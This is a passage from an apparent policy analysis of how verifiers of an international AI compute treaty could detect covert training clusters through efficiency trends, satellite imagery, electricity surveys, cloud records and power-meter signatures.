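| 3-fold | Parshall, Epoch AI | 10 months | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 6 months | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 9-fold | Ho and colleagues, best methods | 5 months | 1.0 year | 2.1 years |

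Using the full range of 1 to 50 in Ho and colleagues, the 10 MW column would range from three months to never. The table is still useful to a verifier because the treaty rate and the current rates are far apart. The result depends more on whether an agreement slows research than on which estimate of past progress is right.

On GB200 servers the same run starts at 14 MW, and if training methods improve threefold a year, it falls below 10 MW in three to four months. A developer who took 234 days instead of 90 could already do the original 10^26 FLOP on H100s at 10 MW, which would take less time than waiting ten months for better methods and then training for three. The dates in the table therefore show when even a 90-day run drops below 10 MW.

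Better methods also raise the frontier. Ho and colleagues estimate that a developer with a fixed amount of compute gains about 0.3 points of capability a year from methods alone, on a scale where the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 was a little under 0.6. Without an agreement, large developers would have moved ahead by the time the owner of a small cluster matched a 2026 model. A working agreement holds the legal frontier roughly still while the cluster needed to reach it shrinks, so a hidden cluster that would otherwise always lag could catch up with the frontier and pass it.

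### Whether the gains reach small clusters

All of these projections assume that an efficiency gain is the same at every scale. Ho and colleagues state this assumption but had too little data to test it. Gundlach and colleagues tested it on small language models and found it wrong for the most important advances.

Gundlach and colleagues first removed modern improvements one at a time from a small transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together with the move to transformers from the older LSTM design, they reduced it 7.9-fold, less than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Even after adding other papers' estimates for innovations they had not tested, Gundlach and colleagues could explain less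 than a hundredfold gain at small scale, far short of 22,000-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues found much of the missing gain when they made the models larger. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Chinchilla scaling, a correction to how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training data, also produced a gain that grows with scale. Extrapolated to 2023 compute levels, the total gain from the innovations Gundlach's team studied is 3,360-fold. The switch from LSTMs to transformers and the Chinchilla correction together make up 88 percent of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

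This helps verifiers, because gains measured on the largest runs overstate what a small cluster can get from the same methods. How much it helps depends on the size of the covert run. The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, and the 3,360-fold figure extrapolates from them across many orders of magnitude. A covert run of 10^25 FLOP would be small compared with frontier runs but far larger than these experiments, and methods that work at 10^26 FLOP may be nearly as effective at a tenth of that scale.

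Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a reason to expect a small correction to the recent rates. Companies probably compare each new model with the previous year's methods, and their training runs do not grow very much in a year. In a made-up example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The old methods would have needed 10^26 to match the new model, so the gain looks more than threefold. But at the old scale of 10^25, the new methods only match the old ones at 2.5 × 10^25, so the gain there is 2.5-fold. In the falling-power example, a rate of 2.5 instead of 3 delays the 10 MW date from 10 months to between 12 and 13. A covert developer who uses new methods at a smaller scale than before would lose somewhat more.

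Gundlach and colleagues suggest that much of the apparently steady progress in methods came from steadily larger training runs, whose compute grew about fourfold a year. An agreement that capped training would stop that growth, and progress would slow even if researchers kept having ideas. This makes a rate of progress as low as 1.5-fold under a treaty more believable.

McCandlish, according to IT之家, expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the work on training methods, even if runs do not get much larger. Scher and colleagues would restrict such research by law. They think enforcement is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for it, which is few enough for interviews and whistleblower programs to work. Their argument is weaker if a few people with many copies of an existing model can do the same work, and the agreement they propose would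 leave current models in use. The 1.5-fold rate is therefore more an assumption about enforcement than a forecast from data.

### Starting from an open-weight model

The falling-power example involves a developer who trains a model from scratch. A covert developer could instead start with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, and train it further. The verifier's meters would record only this further training, because someone else already did the long initial training. An agreement can stop the release of new open-weight models, but it cannot recall copies that people have already made.

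The compute saved by starting from an existing model depends on how much capability the developer still needs to add. Suppose the best available model took 10^25 FLOP to train and the developer wants one that takes 3 × 10^25. Continuing to train the available model would still take about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the site would shrink by only a third. The saving is far larger if post-training alone can supply the missing capability.

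Figures that Kaplan released suggest that post-training can improve a model's capabilities a lot. 机器之心 reports that three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, all had a pretraining loss of 0.279. This loss measures how well a model predicts text before post-training, and lower is better. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks much as Ho and colleagues do, the three models scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost identical losses but scored 127 and 149. This 22-point gap is larger than the 16-point gap between Fable 5, released in June 2026, and Anthropic's strongest internal model in November.

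None of this shows how much compute the post-training took. Someone who downloads a model's parameters also doesn't get the large staffs these companies had or, in Anthropic's case, the thousands of training environments. But a post-training site could be very small. Under the previous section's assumptions, sixteen H100s drawing 26 kW would take 90 days to reach the 10^23 FLOP cap that Scher and colleagues set on post-training. A run a hundred times larger, at 10^25 FLOP, would need 2.6 MW to finish in the same time.

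### Which training total is dangerous

The dispute over the 10^24 limit is largely about these trends. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, so they need a limit that will still be safe after years of better methods. They also consider a low limit tolerable, since people could keep using existing models and only new training would stop. The smaller runs that need approval could use only methods from an approved list, so inspectors who found an unlisted method in one would have evidence of forbidden research.

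A critic could argue that the limit of 16 H100s for unregistered clusters is too low, because far larger training runs have already taken place without a catastrophe. Outside estimates put the largest at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which 16 H100s would need about a thousand years to repeat. The critic might therefore raise the limit to 64 chips, while allowing for a tenfold improvement in training methods. Even with that improvement, 64 chips would need 25 years to match today's frontier using 8-bit arithmetic, or 50 using 16-bit.

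The tenfold allowance is the weak point. Methods improve tenfold in less than six years at a rate of 1.5-fold a year, and in about two years at threefold. If improvement continues at the treaty rate, 64 chips could match a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP after about 12 years of better methods followed by a two-year run. With 16 chips, the methods would need to improve for about 15 years before the run. If frontier capability really takes 10^26 FLOP, as Kaplan's statement suggests, both periods of improvement would be about four years shorter.

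By the same arithmetic, raising the limit tenfold, from 10^24 to 10^25, would let a legal run match today's frontier 5.7 years sooner at the treaty rate. If research restrictions held progress to 20 percent a year, the match would come 12.6 years sooner, but the total time available would also be much longer. Someone who wants a five-year pause has little reason to insist on 10^24, but for a pause of decades, even 10^24 may be too high unless the research ban works very well. Scher and colleagues say that their proposal would be sufficient if governments adopted it today and that further advances would weaken it.

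The absence of a catastrophe so far supports the view that a training run of 10^24 FLOP with today's methods is safe, which few people dispute. It is much weaker evidence about a 10^24 FLOP run with the methods of 2037, which at the treaty rate would produce a model about as capable as a frontier model of 2026. It is also much weaker evidence about what developers might do with 10^26 FLOP by then.

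A low limit makes the verifier's job harder in principle, because a 90-day run at 10^24 FLOP needs only 160 H100s. Scher and colleagues call their restrictions practical to verify partly because frontier development takes thousands of chips, but a run at 10^24 FLOP doesn't need that many, while one at 10^26 does. However, a party that secretly trained a model with 10^25 FLOP in the first year would exceed the limit tenfold and still use only a tenth of the compute behind a frontier model. At the start, the verifier most needs to catch runs near 10^26 FLOP. These would take sites of 14 to 26 MW if the developer is in a hurry and about 2 to 3 MW if the developer takes two years. After eleven years at the treaty rate, the sites would draw 140 to 260 kW for the hurried run and about 20 to 30 kW for the two-year run.

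## Satellite image tests: the smallest data center that can be recognized

Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellite images to reliably reveal data centers above 10 MW. That would catch a training run of 10^26 FLOP done quickly, but not one spread over two years. They base the threshold on one test of an image classifier and an argument about cooling equipment, both of which leave considerable room for error.

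### What an analyst looks for

Epoch AI looks for three features that together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or a factory: cooling equipment on the roof or around the building, rows of backup generators beside it, and a nearby substation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026) recommends images at 50 centimeters per pixel or finer. The small fans on some cooling units are generally distinct only in images finer than 30 centimeters per pixel. Trucks and loading areas are evidence against a data center, and a large building with nothing else around its edges is probably a warehouse.

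Cooling matters most because it indicates how much power a site uses. Nearly all the electricity that goes into a server comes out as heat, so the owner has to install cooling in proportion to the load. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, told 404 Media, in *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* (2025), that the team often has little other information about power, and that it can estimate compute and cost once it knows the power. Epoch AI's formula is

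IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

The overhead term allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of a cooling unit from its type, floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans, using the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. At a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, and the model gave 210.5 MW of cooling. The water flow listed in a permit implies almost exactly the same figure. The estimate works out to about 15 MW per fan, so a 10 MW site would need only a small cooling plant.

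Epoch AI expects four in five of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI's analysts once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

Images can also show whether the equipment is running. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA*, an entry on an 82 MW site in Virginia, judges one building operational from colored smears on the cooling-tower fans, which appear when something moves while the satellite is taking the picture.

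A lack of visible cooling equipment doesn't currently rule out a data center of any size. The New Carlisle site in Indiana has more than a gigawatt of IT power but no visible cooling equipment. According to Epoch AI, it cools its servers directly with air, like many other Amazon data centers. Analysts can still recognize such buildings by comparing them with known Amazon sites, and Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as servers draw more power per square meter.

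### What Epoch AI's catalog covers

On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its catalog covered 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Its November 2025 estimate, quoted by 404 Media, was 15 percent. The share rose because Epoch AI added more sites, not because satellites improved by a similar amount. The share still missing therefore reflects the effort spent on the search as much as the limits of what a satellite can see.

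Smaller sites are missing partly because Epoch AI mostly works through data centers in order of computing capacity and usually leaves out those that opened before 2024. Most of its leads also come from company announcements, news stories, social media posts and existing databases, where large sites are more likely to appear. Epoch AI says that sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of compute, and it has cataloged some of them. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Marble NC*, for example, describes a 36 MW site with the computing capacity of 43,000 H100s, but the power figure came from a public disclosure.

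This gap is a problem for a verifier because seven of the eight H100 clusters calculated earlier for the proposed training limits would draw less than 100 MW. Only the eighth, for a 90-day run of 10^27 FLOP, would need a site of the size that Epoch AI covers best.

Finding a data center is also harder than recognizing one, because an analyst searching a whole province must first decide where to look. The Federation of American Scientists considers visible-light images poorly suited to this search. It warns that even data centers of 50 to 100 MW or more may look too generic to find without prior knowledge of their location. Smaller ones may occupy part of an existing commercial or industrial building.

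### Clymer's classifier

The 10 MW threshold comes from a test of a classifier that the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025. The program sorts images of buildings into data centers and everything else. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every data center above 10 MW in the sample and missed every one below, but there were only four of those, with capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. The sample's notes describe the smallest as a small university cluster.

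Four misses are weak evidence, because a classifier that could recognize half of all such sites would still miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time. The true detection rate for small sites could therefore be anywhere from zero to roughly one-half. None of the four sites was between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the test can't show where in that range the classifier starts to fail. A run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s would need a cluster in this range if it lasted between about eight months and two years.

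The perfect score above 10 MW is hard to judge too, because Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the number of large sites. At the 95 percent confidence level, the true detection rate could be as low as 74 percent if there were ten sites, or 90 percent if there were thirty. They also give no details of the procedure and do not report how many other buildings the program mislabeled as data centers. A program that flagged every building with machinery on its roof might also find all the large sites, but it would be useless in a search.

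In *Infra-Bench CLS*, Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test that did penalize false alarms. They trained seven AI models to sort satellite images of infrastructure into classes such as airports, solar farms and data centers. The best model's F1 score on data centers was 77.6 percent. F1 gives equal weight to the share of data centers found and the share of alarms that were correct. Scores for power facilities were much lower, at 27.5 to 46.2 percent.

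At 10 meters per pixel, the images were much coarser than Clymer's task seems to need. A building of 2,000 square meters covers only twenty pixels, and a cooling fan is smaller than one. The test was easy in other respects, because every image was centered on a facility and the alternatives were other kinds of infrastructure, with no warehouses, factories or offices. Guthrie and colleagues did not break down the results by power capacity, so their test isn't evidence for or against a limit at 10 MW.

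### Cooling equipment at three sizes

Koopmanschap and Barten also have a physical reason to expect a limit near 10 MW. Owners can cool smaller clusters with equipment that is common on ordinary buildings.

| Cluster | Heat to remove | Typical cooling equipment | The same kind of equipment on US commercial buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chiller plants | Cooling towers on 3 percent of buildings up to 18,500 m² and 43 percent of larger ones |
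| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or a concrete pad | Central chillers on 3 percent of buildings, with 19 percent of floor space |
| 100 H100e | 100 kW | Two to six small cooling units with outdoor condensers | Packaged air conditioners on 43 percent of buildings, with 58 percent of floor space |

*Heat figures are Koopmanschap and Barten's, at 1 kW per H100e.*

At the largest of these sizes, the cluster can be recognized because it has a group of tall cooling towers but its building is much smaller than most buildings with cooling towers. Koopmanschap and Barten, following Clymer, assume a building of only 2,000 square meters for 10,000 chips.

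Existing data centers suggest that the building would often be larger than 2,000 square meters. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) gives a median of about 1.5 kW per square meter, so a 10 MW site would take up about 6,500 square meters. A 100 MW data center under construction in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, has a planned footprint of 100,000 square meters, or 10,000 for every 10 MW. AI servers are denser than most of the equipment in older data centers, so 2,000 square meters is possible. Even a building of 10,000 square meters would be in the size group where only 3 percent have a cooling tower, although a tower would look less out of place there than on a smaller building.

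At 1,000 H100e, the chillers look like those of a hospital, hotel, supermarket or mid-size office. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore call them unremarkable, but their own percentages don't quite support this, since central chillers are on 3 percent of commercial buildings and so are about as rare as cooling towers on the smaller ones. The chillers stand out less because a few of them are in proportion to many buildings, whereas an analyst can see that a 10 MW cooling plant is too big for its building. But at 0.2 square meters per chip, a hall for 1,000 chips would cover only 200 square meters, and a hospital's chiller would also look odd beside a building the size of a house. The analyst loses that clue when the cluster shares a larger building with something else.

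A cluster of 100 H100e fits in a 12-meter container, and its cooling units look like ordinary air conditioners. Koopmanschap and Barten find nothing distinctive about it from outside. It would need about 144 days to reach the MIRI draft's ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP.

The boundary between the first two rows depends partly on cost. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW, according to the engineering sources that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, but owners of large sites don't always choose them. Epoch AI's images show that OpenAI's Abilene site uses rows of air-cooled chillers with 24 fans each. The Colossus site in Memphis has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. With chillers rated at 300 tons, or about 1 MW each, a 10 MW site would need around ten and a 1 MW site only one. The visible difference between the two would then be the number of identical chillers, which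 would fall gradually with the size of the site rather than sharply at 10 MW.

All of these signs depend on how much heat a data center gives off, so the smallest data center that satellites can recognize is defined by its power use in megawatts. As chips improve, the same amount of power supports more computing.

### False alarms among a million buildings

A classifier that does well on a test can still raise mostly false alarms in a search, because very few of the buildings it checks are targets. Pinelo, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers*, measured this effect in a program that detects a type of ocean wave in radar images. When half the test images contained a wave, 79 percent of the program's alarms were correct. In real use, where only about one image in twenty contains a wave, 19 percent were correct.

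Hidden clusters would be far rarer than one in twenty. Suppose a country has a million buildings of a plausible size, ten of them hold a hidden cluster, and a classifier recognizes nine of the ten. The table shows how many buildings without a cluster it would also flag at different false-alarm rates.

| False-alarm rate | Basis | Innocent buildings flagged | Real sites among all flagged buildings |
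|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Flagging every smaller building with a cooling tower | 30,000 | 1 in 3,300 |
| 0.7% | Kiln detector on power plants, before retraining | 7,000 | 1 in 780 |
| 0.02% | The same detector after retraining | 210 | 1 in 24 |
| 0.001% | Illustration | 10 | 1 in 2 |

The two middle rates come from *Scalable Methods for Brick Kiln Detection and Compliance Monitoring from Satellite Imagery* (2024), which describes a program that looks for brick kilns in India. The program sometimes mistook power plants for kilns, since both have chimneys. It made 33 such mistakes on 4,738 images of power plants, and one after its developers retrained it on other power plant images.

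That improvement would be hard to repeat across a whole country. The developers knew which look-alike was causing trouble and had thousands of pictures of it, whereas data centers can resemble warehouses, factories, cold stores and other buildings in a business park. The rate is also imprecise because it is based on a single mistake. The true rate could easily be five times as high, which would mean about 1,000 false alarms instead of 210.

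Whether 7,000 false alarms are too many depends on how the verifier follows them up. At five minutes an image, one analyst could review them all in about fifteen working weeks, but sending inspectors to 7,000 buildings would be infeasible. A classifier is therefore most useful as a first filter, after which human analysts can check the flagged sites in sharper images and then against permits or electricity records.

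A verifier could also raise the confidence threshold at which the classifier flags a site, but it would then miss more real sites. When Pinelo and colleagues raised their program's threshold, false alarms fell by 77 percent, but the share of waves it found dropped from 96 to 82 percent. They could accept this because the satellite returns to the same places every twelve days and later versions of the program search the archive again. A verifier could repeat a search too, but that mainly helps with random misses, such as a building under a cloud. A data center that looks like an office will probably still look like one in the next picture.

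With a smaller size limit, a search flags more ordinary buildings, because more buildings are large enough to hold the cluster and more of those have the same cooling equipment. A search for 100 H100e that looked only for packaged air conditioners would flag 430,000 of a million commercial buildings.

Recognizing a building as a data center may not reveal what it is used for. In December 2025 SatVu, a British company that sells thermal images, published one of a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. It showed cooling systems and substations, two of the three features that Epoch AI looks for. Ordinary cloud data centers usually have all three. For a site above 10 MW, an image can refute an owner's claim that it is a warehouse, but gives much less reason to doubt a claim that it is a mine or a cloud data center.

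### What intelligence agencies could add

The 10 MW threshold applies to sites that nobody tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten say that deliberately concealed clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e cannot be ruled out. A verifier who finds no data center above 10 MW in ordinary satellite images therefore can't conclude that none exists.

The threshold also doesn't show that smaller sites are safe from discovery. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that it depends on one piece of open research, that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have unpublished abilities. Aircraft and drones can take pictures from an angle with centimeter resolution. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would resolve some of the doubtful cases below 10 MW, but aircraft need access to the other country's airspace.

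Thermal images might also help identify data centers. SatVu launched a satellite in March 2026 that can record heat at 3.5 meters per pixel, so a building of 2,000 square meters would cover about 160 pixels. The Federation of American Scientists expects useful signs of data halls, chillers and substations to be visible at that resolution, but lists this as a subject for future research. It describes automated detection of data centers as still mostly conceptual.

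Agencies also have archived images, which let an analyst check the owner's account of when and how a building went up. Images of a new hall's foundations can also show how many rows of racks it will hold. On April 21, 2025, the company building the Ajman data center announced that its steel structures were complete, but an image from April 3 showed unfinished foundations, and in August the steel frame was still at best nearing completion. This check works best for new buildings, since installing a cluster in an existing one may involve little visible construction.

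A tip about where to look would help most. After reading that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's analysts searched images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land and recognized the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. If a tip narrowed the search from the million buildings to 1,000, with one hidden cluster among them, a classifier with the kiln detector's original error rate would flag about seven buildings by mistake. Inspectors could visit all seven, and the cluster too if the classifier had flagged it.

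## Electricity surveys: how many mines, data centers and factories draw the same power

Verifiers will often have no tip to narrow the search, and will then need to know how many innocent sites draw as much power as the cluster they are looking for. Clusters of 1, 10, 30 and 100 MW cover most of the runs discussed so far. About 30 MW, for example, is enough for a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP or a two-year run of 10^27.

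Nobody seems to have surveyed electricity users with covert training in mind. The available counts come from different years, and some cover only the United States, so they are accurate to within an order of magnitude at best.

### Crypto mines

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, counted 137 American mines. According to its *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024), the agency could establish the maximum draw of only 101 of them, which total 10,275 MW and average about 100 MW. Both 500 MW mines are at a former aluminum smelter in Rockdale, Texas.

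EIA doesn't break mines down by size, but its total of 10,275 MW for 101 mines implies some minimum counts. If no mine exceeds 500 MW, at least 19 must be larger than 10 MW and at least 16 larger than 30 MW. The real numbers are probably much higher. EIA says that individual mines can have 10,000 to 20,000 machines. By Parshall's calculation, the 240,000 machines that Iran seized over three years drew about 3.3 kW each. At that rate, a mine of the size EIA describes would draw 33 to 66 MW, so a 30 MW cluster would be about the size of an ordinary mine.

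Small mines are much harder to count. EIA compiled its list from trade publications, company reports, news articles and miners' letters to Congress, where a 1 MW mine would rarely appear. A second EIA estimate, based on the Bitcoin network's total consumption, gives a rough ceiling on their number. It puts American mining at 25 to 91 terawatt-hours a year. The 101 mines would use about 70 of those if they ran at 80 percent of capacity, leaving at most 21 terawatt-hours for all other mines. That is an average load of 2,400 MW, enough for 2,400 mines of 1 MW each. The ceiling could be well off, because the 80 percent is EIA's guess from a few sites and the American share of world mining used in the estimate dates from January 2022.

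No newer count has replaced EIA's. The agency planned a mandatory monthly survey of miners for February to July 2024 but discontinued it. The Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026) still uses the January 2024 figures and warns that EIA's map of the 52 mines with a known location and capacity is not a complete inventory. Two bills in Congress would require more data from mines and data centers.

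An AI cluster is harder to pass off as a crypto mine outside the United States. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2024 survey covering about 48 percent of the Bitcoin network, in which American companies accounted for 75 percent of the reported power consumption and Canadian companies for 7 percent. No other country reached 4 percent. China cracked down on mining in 2021, though some continued illegally. A Chinese official who claimed that a 30 MW load was a mine would have to explain why the government tolerated it.

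Mines also differ from training clusters in ways that a verifier can check without a visit. They shut down or cut back when electricity is expensive. In Texas, the grid operator enlisted large users to cut up to 1,530 MW at peak demand, and EIA describes miners as major participants. A supposed mine that ran through every price spike would be odd, although cutting its load would not prove it was a mine. A real mine also usually belongs to a pool, a group of miners who combine their computing power and share the rewards. Regulators in China's Jiangsu province found 4,502 internet addresses used for mining by looking for traffic to pools. A verifier could ask the owner for records of pool traffic and payouts and compare them with the power bill.

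### Mines that become AI data centers

Many mining companies are now moving into AI. Bloomberg's *AI Pivot Pushes Bitcoin Miners Toward a 70% Revenue Milestone* (2026) reported in April that the companies were on track to earn most of their revenue from AI by the end of the year. Falling token prices and rising energy costs had sped up a shift that began about three years earlier. In June, Amir's *A top data center provider is spending $500 million* (2026) reported that the developer AiOnX was buying a major stake in the mining company Genesis Digital Assets and planned to turn Genesis's sites into AI cloud centers. By November, Core Scientific planned to leave mining by December 31 and CleanSpark had signed a $6.6 billion AI lease, according to PRISM MarketView's *CleanSpark and Core Scientific Bet Big on AI* (2026). American Bitcoin and BitFuFu were among the few companies still concentrating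 on mining.

All of this news is about companies, and there seems to be no reliable count of converted sites. Revenue is a poor substitute because a company could earn most of its money from one large AI lease while still mining at its other sites.

Conversions of mines to AI sites make it harder for a covert site to pass as a mine in one respect, because they leave fewer real mines. In the earlier example of one covert site among 137 apparent mines, turning half of them into openly declared AI sites would double the chance that any remaining one is covert, to about 1.5 percent. But conversions also make it normal to find builders, new cooling equipment and AI servers at a place that appears as a mine on an old list. The owner of a covert site could say that it was being converted. That explanation would fail as soon as a verifier asked for the site's declaration, since most of the proposed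 agreements require one for a site with that many AI chips.

An agreement could also require owners to declare mines, as Parshall assumes it would. This looks easy for large mines, because the known list is short and most of the owners already deal with regulators or investors. An owner who did not declare a mine would break the rules, whatever the mine contained. Nobody has a list of small mines today, so the parties would have to create one. Grid operators could supply part of it. By early 2024, the Texas operator had received requests to connect 41 gigawatts of new mines, four times the capacity of the 101 known ones.

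### Ordinary data centers

Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in *Compute at Scale* (2023) that between 10,000 and 30,000 data centers worldwide had a capacity of more than 0.1 MW, and that 335 to 1,325 of these exceeded 10 MW. If the number falls by the same factor with each tenfold increase in size, about 2,000 to 6,000 were above 1 MW. These figures are now out of date. The four large AI sites listed earlier together have as much IT power as 344 data centers of 10 MW.

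Many small data centers are rooms inside other buildings. About 116,000 American commercial buildings had such a room, according to a 2018 government survey that Parshall cites. The survey had no category for standalone data centers, so it cannot show how many there were.

The owner of an undeclared data center would have to claim that it held no AI chips, or too few to matter. Records from cloud companies would not show whether this was true, because they cover one provider at a time and leave out hardware that companies keep on their own premises (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). An inspector inside the building could find out quickly, and an international agency could inspect even 1,325 buildings worldwide over several years.

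### A run inside a declared campus

A developer that already has a declared AI site does not need to disguise the building to hide a training run. At New Carlisle, a 26 MW run would use less than 3 percent of the IT power, and a 260 MW run would use about a quarter. The site's size, cooling and monthly electricity bill would not reveal either run, so the verifier has to find out what the chips are doing.

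Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that cloud companies could detect customers who split or disguise a large training run to stay below a reporting limit, using records that the companies mostly keep already. The provider would check each job's total operations, operations per second and bandwidth between servers against fixed limits. A job above all three limits would count as training, and a job above any one of them as potential training. The provider would then add up each customer's suspect jobs if they follow one another, or if they run at the same time and exchange a lot of data. If the total operations or the combined speed were too high, inspectors would investigate.

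The argument's best point is that disguise can only add activity. An operator can surround a training run with fake internet traffic, but the run must still perform its operations and move its data, so it still exceeds the limits.

The result then depends on where the limits are set. For a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of about 10^24 FLOP per job, and a speed limit low enough that a frontier model would take at least three years to train. Performing 10^26 FLOP in three years requires about 10^18 operations per second, or 1,300 H100s drawing 2 MW. The 26 MW run would exceed that speed about twelvefold. But if the legal threshold were 10^24 FLOP, as Scher and colleagues propose, the speed limit would equal the output of 13 H100s, and the provider would have to flag every customer who rented two standard servers.

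Even at the higher threshold, the rule would flag a lot of inference, because a large service that answers users' questions also performs a huge number of operations. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms, arguing that only a few companies can afford frontier training. That argument was easier to accept when fewer companies ran AI services at this scale. Inspectors would still need to tell training from inference on the flagged machines, and *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a classifier designed to do this. It is less clear how well such classifiers work when an operator is determined to evade them. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* cites one, by Rahman and Tajdari, that uses measurements from the chips themselves. It was 98.2 percent accurate on ordinary workloads, but only 43 to 87 percent accurate on the hardest ones after an operator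 had disguised them.

Seferis and Fist did not test any of their proposal experimentally. A more basic problem for verifying a treaty is that they assume providers will identify their customers and report honestly. A provider has good reason to report a customer who is breaking the law, but if its own government is behind the run, it may have no choice but to falsify the records.

### Reading training from a power meter

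A verifier that owns the meter doesn't have to trust the provider. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* describes how such a meter could detect training. In synchronous training, all the chips compute at high power and then exchange results at lower power, repeating this cycle about once a second. Inference has no such shared cycle. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. An ordinary utility meter that records every 15 minutes would miss the pattern.

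The rhythm of a real run drifts as chips heat up or network links slow down, so a test for one fixed frequency soon loses it. Kimpson, Baker and Graham borrowed a method from sonar that follows a moving signal. They cut five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames and measure how far each frequency stands out in each frame. Then they look for the path through the frames with the highest score:

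score = (sum of L − sum of jumps) ÷ number of frames

L is the logarithm of a frequency's strength relative to the typical strength in its frame. A jump is the change in frequency from one frame to the next, measured in steps of 0.0625 hertz. A training rhythm gets a high score because it stays strong and its frequency changes slowly. In random noise, a path can reach the strongest frequency in every frame only by making large jumps.

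When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96 percent of runs, with false alarms in 1 percent of the five-minute windows. At that rate, a site that was not training AI would set off about three false alarms a day, so the researchers also combined each day's windows into a single test, which had a false-alarm rate of about one in a thousand.

Of the eight methods tested for disturbing the rhythm, only one hid much from the tracker. In its strongest form, it hid training in 73 percent of windows, but the day-long test still caught 87 percent of such runs. Most of the remaining 13 percent would have escaped however long the verifier watched. With this evasion, a small test model needed 93 percent more compute to reach the same result. If large models needed the same increase, the 26 MW run would become a 50 MW run.

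These results are promising, but the researchers had no measurements from a real facility with many chips. They generated all the power readings from a model. They built the inference part of that model themselves, and it has not yet been compared with real data.

For a large campus, the more serious gap is that the tests didn't cover runs with such a small share of the load. The training run used 90 percent of the site's AI power in the main tests, and the smallest share tested was 20 percent. A 26 MW run on a gigawatt campus would use less than 3 percent. The strength of a rhythm in the power spectrum grows with the square of the run's power, so the signal would be about 60 times weaker than at the 20 percent share. The background might also be steadier, because fluctuations in many separate inference services partly cancel out, but nobody has tested whether that would make up for the weaker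 signal.

The simplest remedy is to put meters further inside the campus. If each meter covered 100 MW, a 26 MW run in one building would be about a quarter of the load on its meter, which is within the tested range. Ten such meters would cover a gigawatt. The meters should sit between the chips and any batteries or other equipment that smooths the load for the grid, because that equipment could also remove the rhythm.

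An alarm would not prove a violation. Some inference work, such as processing a large batch of documents, can make power draw rise and fall regularly, and so can the hardware's power controls. All the proposed agreements also allow some training. The meter can show that a training run is probably under way, but a verifier needs other evidence to establish which run it is and how large it has become. On a campus with many permitted runs, investigating alarms could be most of the verifier's work.

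### Factories

An owner could describe a whole building as a factory, but the cover is stronger if the cluster draws its power from behind the meter of a real factory, with real deliveries and products. The factory must use enough electricity for the cluster to go unnoticed, which Parshall assumes means at least five times the cluster's load.

A 30 MW cluster would therefore need a host site that draws at least 150 MW on average. Excluding crypto mines and data centers, Parshall counts about fifty such sites in the United States: refineries, chemical complexes, steel mills, metal smelters, chlor-alkali plants (which make chlorine and caustic soda) and semiconductor factories. Parshall built the estimate partly from named facilities, so a verifier would already have most of the list.

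These sites generate about half of their own power, which a utility's meter does not record. But a cluster is a larger share of whichever source supplies it than of the site's total. At a site that averages 160 MW, half from the grid and half from its own turbines, a 32 MW cluster equals one-fifth of the total but two-fifths of either source. If the extra power came from the grid, the utility would see purchases rise by 40 percent. If it came from the turbines, the plant would have to burn more fuel, sell less power or make less of its product. American power plants report their generation every month, grid operators meter the power that plants sell, and lower output would appear in production statistics and emissions reports. A verifier could compare these records but would need engineers who know the industry.

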